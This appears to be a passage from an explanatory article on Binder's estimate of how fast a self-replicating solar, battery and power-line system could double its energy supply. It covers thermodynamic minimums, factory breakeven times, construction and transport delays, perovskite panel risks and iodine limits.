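Making the materials takes a minimum amount of energy, whatever the technology. Iron ore, for example, is iron bound to oxygen, and separating the two takes energy. Chemists calculate the minimum from the Gibbs free energy, a measure of how much useful work a chemical change takes or releases. For most materials, it is between a few megajoules and a few tens of megajoules per kilogram.

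Iron and aluminium production already uses fairly close to the minimum possible energy. Aluminium needs at least 29 megajoules per kilogram, and a smelter uses about 54 (15 megawatt-hours per tonne). Steel needs at least 6.6 megajoules per kilogram, and Binder assumes 13. The best plants have stayed within roughly a factor of two of the minimum for decades, because getting closer requires extra heat-recovery equipment, which itself takes energy to build.

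The chemical minimum energy for producing copper is below zero, because its usual ores contain sulphur, and oxidising the sulphur releases more energy than freeing the copper requires. Producers still need a lot of energy because they have to dig up and crush about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal.

If every process ran at its thermodynamic minimum, the design with storage and a 1,000-kilometre line would take 3.4 days instead of 10.4 to generate the energy used to build it. This threefold gain is probably unreachable, and it is much smaller than the roughly 35-fold gain from cutting today's time of about a year to ten days, which comes mainly from using less material.

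### Adding the factories and the delays

The ten-day figure leaves out the energy it takes to build smelters, battery plants and trucks. The omission hardly matters in an ordinary economy, because a smelter runs for decades and that energy is small compared with what it uses over its life. In a fast-growing economy, most smelters are new and have made little metal. If the economy grows at a rate g, the average machine has been running for 1/g.

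Binder compares the energy needed to build each plant with its output using a breakeven time, which is how long the plant must run before its products embody as much energy as was used to build it. A lightweight aluminium smelting cell takes 2.6 terajoules to build, and the aluminium it makes in a year embodies 62 terajoules, so it breaks even in about 16 days. If the average cell is 19 days old, building the cells adds more than 80% to the energy needed to make the aluminium.

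Adding up all 36 processes gives an energy payback time, in days, of:

T = 10.4 + 154 × g

The first term is the energy for the materials, and the second is the energy for the factories. The second term rises with the growth rate because faster growth makes the factories younger on average. Growth is limited to g = 1/T, which gives a payback time T of 18.7 days and a doubling time of 13 days. Counting the factories nearly doubles the payback time.

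Delays matter too, because the energy used before the system starts up comes from an economy that is smaller than it will be at startup. The table gives the results for 1,000 kilometres of line with storage.

| What the calculation includes | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Materials only | 7 days |
| Materials, with processing delays | 9 days |
| Materials and lightweight factories | 13 days |
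| Materials and lightweight factories, with all delays | 16 days |
| Materials and factories like today's, without delays | 32 days |

Manufacturing takes little of this time. Most steps last a few hours, and on average the energy is used only 2.4 days before the system starts delivering power. Much of that delay is the wait for sunrise after installation. Refining copper and nickel takes a week, but these metals account for only about 4% of the energy.

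Transport could easily take longer. Materials make two or three journeys between the mine and the solar field. If each took five days, including loading and waiting, the total delay would grow by 10 to 15 days, and the doubling time for the materials alone would rise from 9 days to about 15. Doubling every processing time would raise the doubling time only to 10 days. Binder finds that even with 12 days for each journey, all his designs, factories included, could double in 10 days to a month.

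The construction times are harder to believe. Binder allows two to three weeks to build most plants and up to five for the hottest ones, whose brick linings crack if they heat up too fast. Tesla's Shanghai plant, one of the quickest large factories ever built, took about eight months from groundbreaking to its first trial cars. If every plant took six months to build and used energy evenly over that time, the same method would give a doubling time of nearly five weeks. If every plant took a year, the doubling time would be about seven weeks. Long construction times would therefore slow growth more than any other delay, but the energy supply could still double several times a year.

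### How much depends on unproven technology

Nobody sells panels like these, but laboratory cells with two perovskite layers have reached 28% efficiency, and Binder assumes 25% for a whole panel. Philipps and Warmuth put the best commercial silicon panels at just under 25%, so Binder's assumption requires the plastic film to match them. Large perovskite panels are also difficult to make. A representative of the manufacturer GCL Optoelectronics told pv magazine that laboratories make small cells by spinning liquid across a surface, which doesn't work for full-size panels. The company instead applies the liquid through a narrow slot. It avoids depositing the layers as vapour because the ingredients evaporate at different rates.

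The result depends less on the panels than this suggests. If they took five times as much energy to make, the payback time would rise from ten days to about 17. Early failures would hardly matter either, because with a doubling time of 16 days, panels over three months old would make up only 2% of the total. But with today's silicon panels, the payback time would go back up to around a year.

The supply of iodine for the perovskite looks like a more serious problem. Panels delivering 18 terawatts, close to the world's present energy use, would need 1.6 million tonnes of iodine, or about 50 years of current production. Seawater contains plenty more, but extracting it would take more energy and new plants, so growth would probably slow unless engineers found another material. The batteries depend on a catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours, well short of a year. That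 risk is smaller because the batteries would still be about 50% efficient with ordinary catalysts.

Anthropic's AI model Claude helped develop the design and estimated the size and construction time of each factory. Binder checked the breakeven times against the national accounts. Relative to their output, similar plants today take one to six times as much energy to build as most of his plants, but the ratio for the trucks is 19. With today's amounts of factory capital, the system would still double in about a month, so the conclusion that it could double in weeks doesn't depend on Claude's estimates of factory size.

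One reader of Forethought's research note had already objected that the energy payback time of solar panels rules out very short doubling times for self-replicating factories. Another replied that nothing in physics requires a payback time of a year, citing duckweed as a counterexample. Binder's calculation suggests that the objection holds for current panels but not for the distant future, although duckweed supplies no electricity. Other readers expected fusion or nanotechnology to be faster. Binder thinks fusion plants would take too long to build, and that tiny machines would still need power lines and batteries unless they did all their work close to the panels.

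### Fast power and slow machines

Even if the power supply could double in 16 days, the supply of machine tools, steel and other capital goods would limit the rest of the economy to slower growth. When Binder makes energy free in his model of today's economy, the growth rate rises only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, and the doubling time falls from seven months to five and a half. Cheap power might therefore triple the growth rate of an electrified economy that today's solar panels limit to 0.48 a year, but other industries would still have to improve enormously before the economy could double in weeks.

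If other industries limited the economy to one doubling a year, making new panels, lines and batteries would take only about 4% of the electricity, not counting the factories. This includes replacing equipment that had worn out after its single year of service, which would account for half of everything made.

Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up with a fast-growing power supply. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and computer chips, which have longer supply chains and are harder to analyse from basic physics. An economy that doubled every 16 days would grow about 50-fold in the three months it takes to make an advanced chip.
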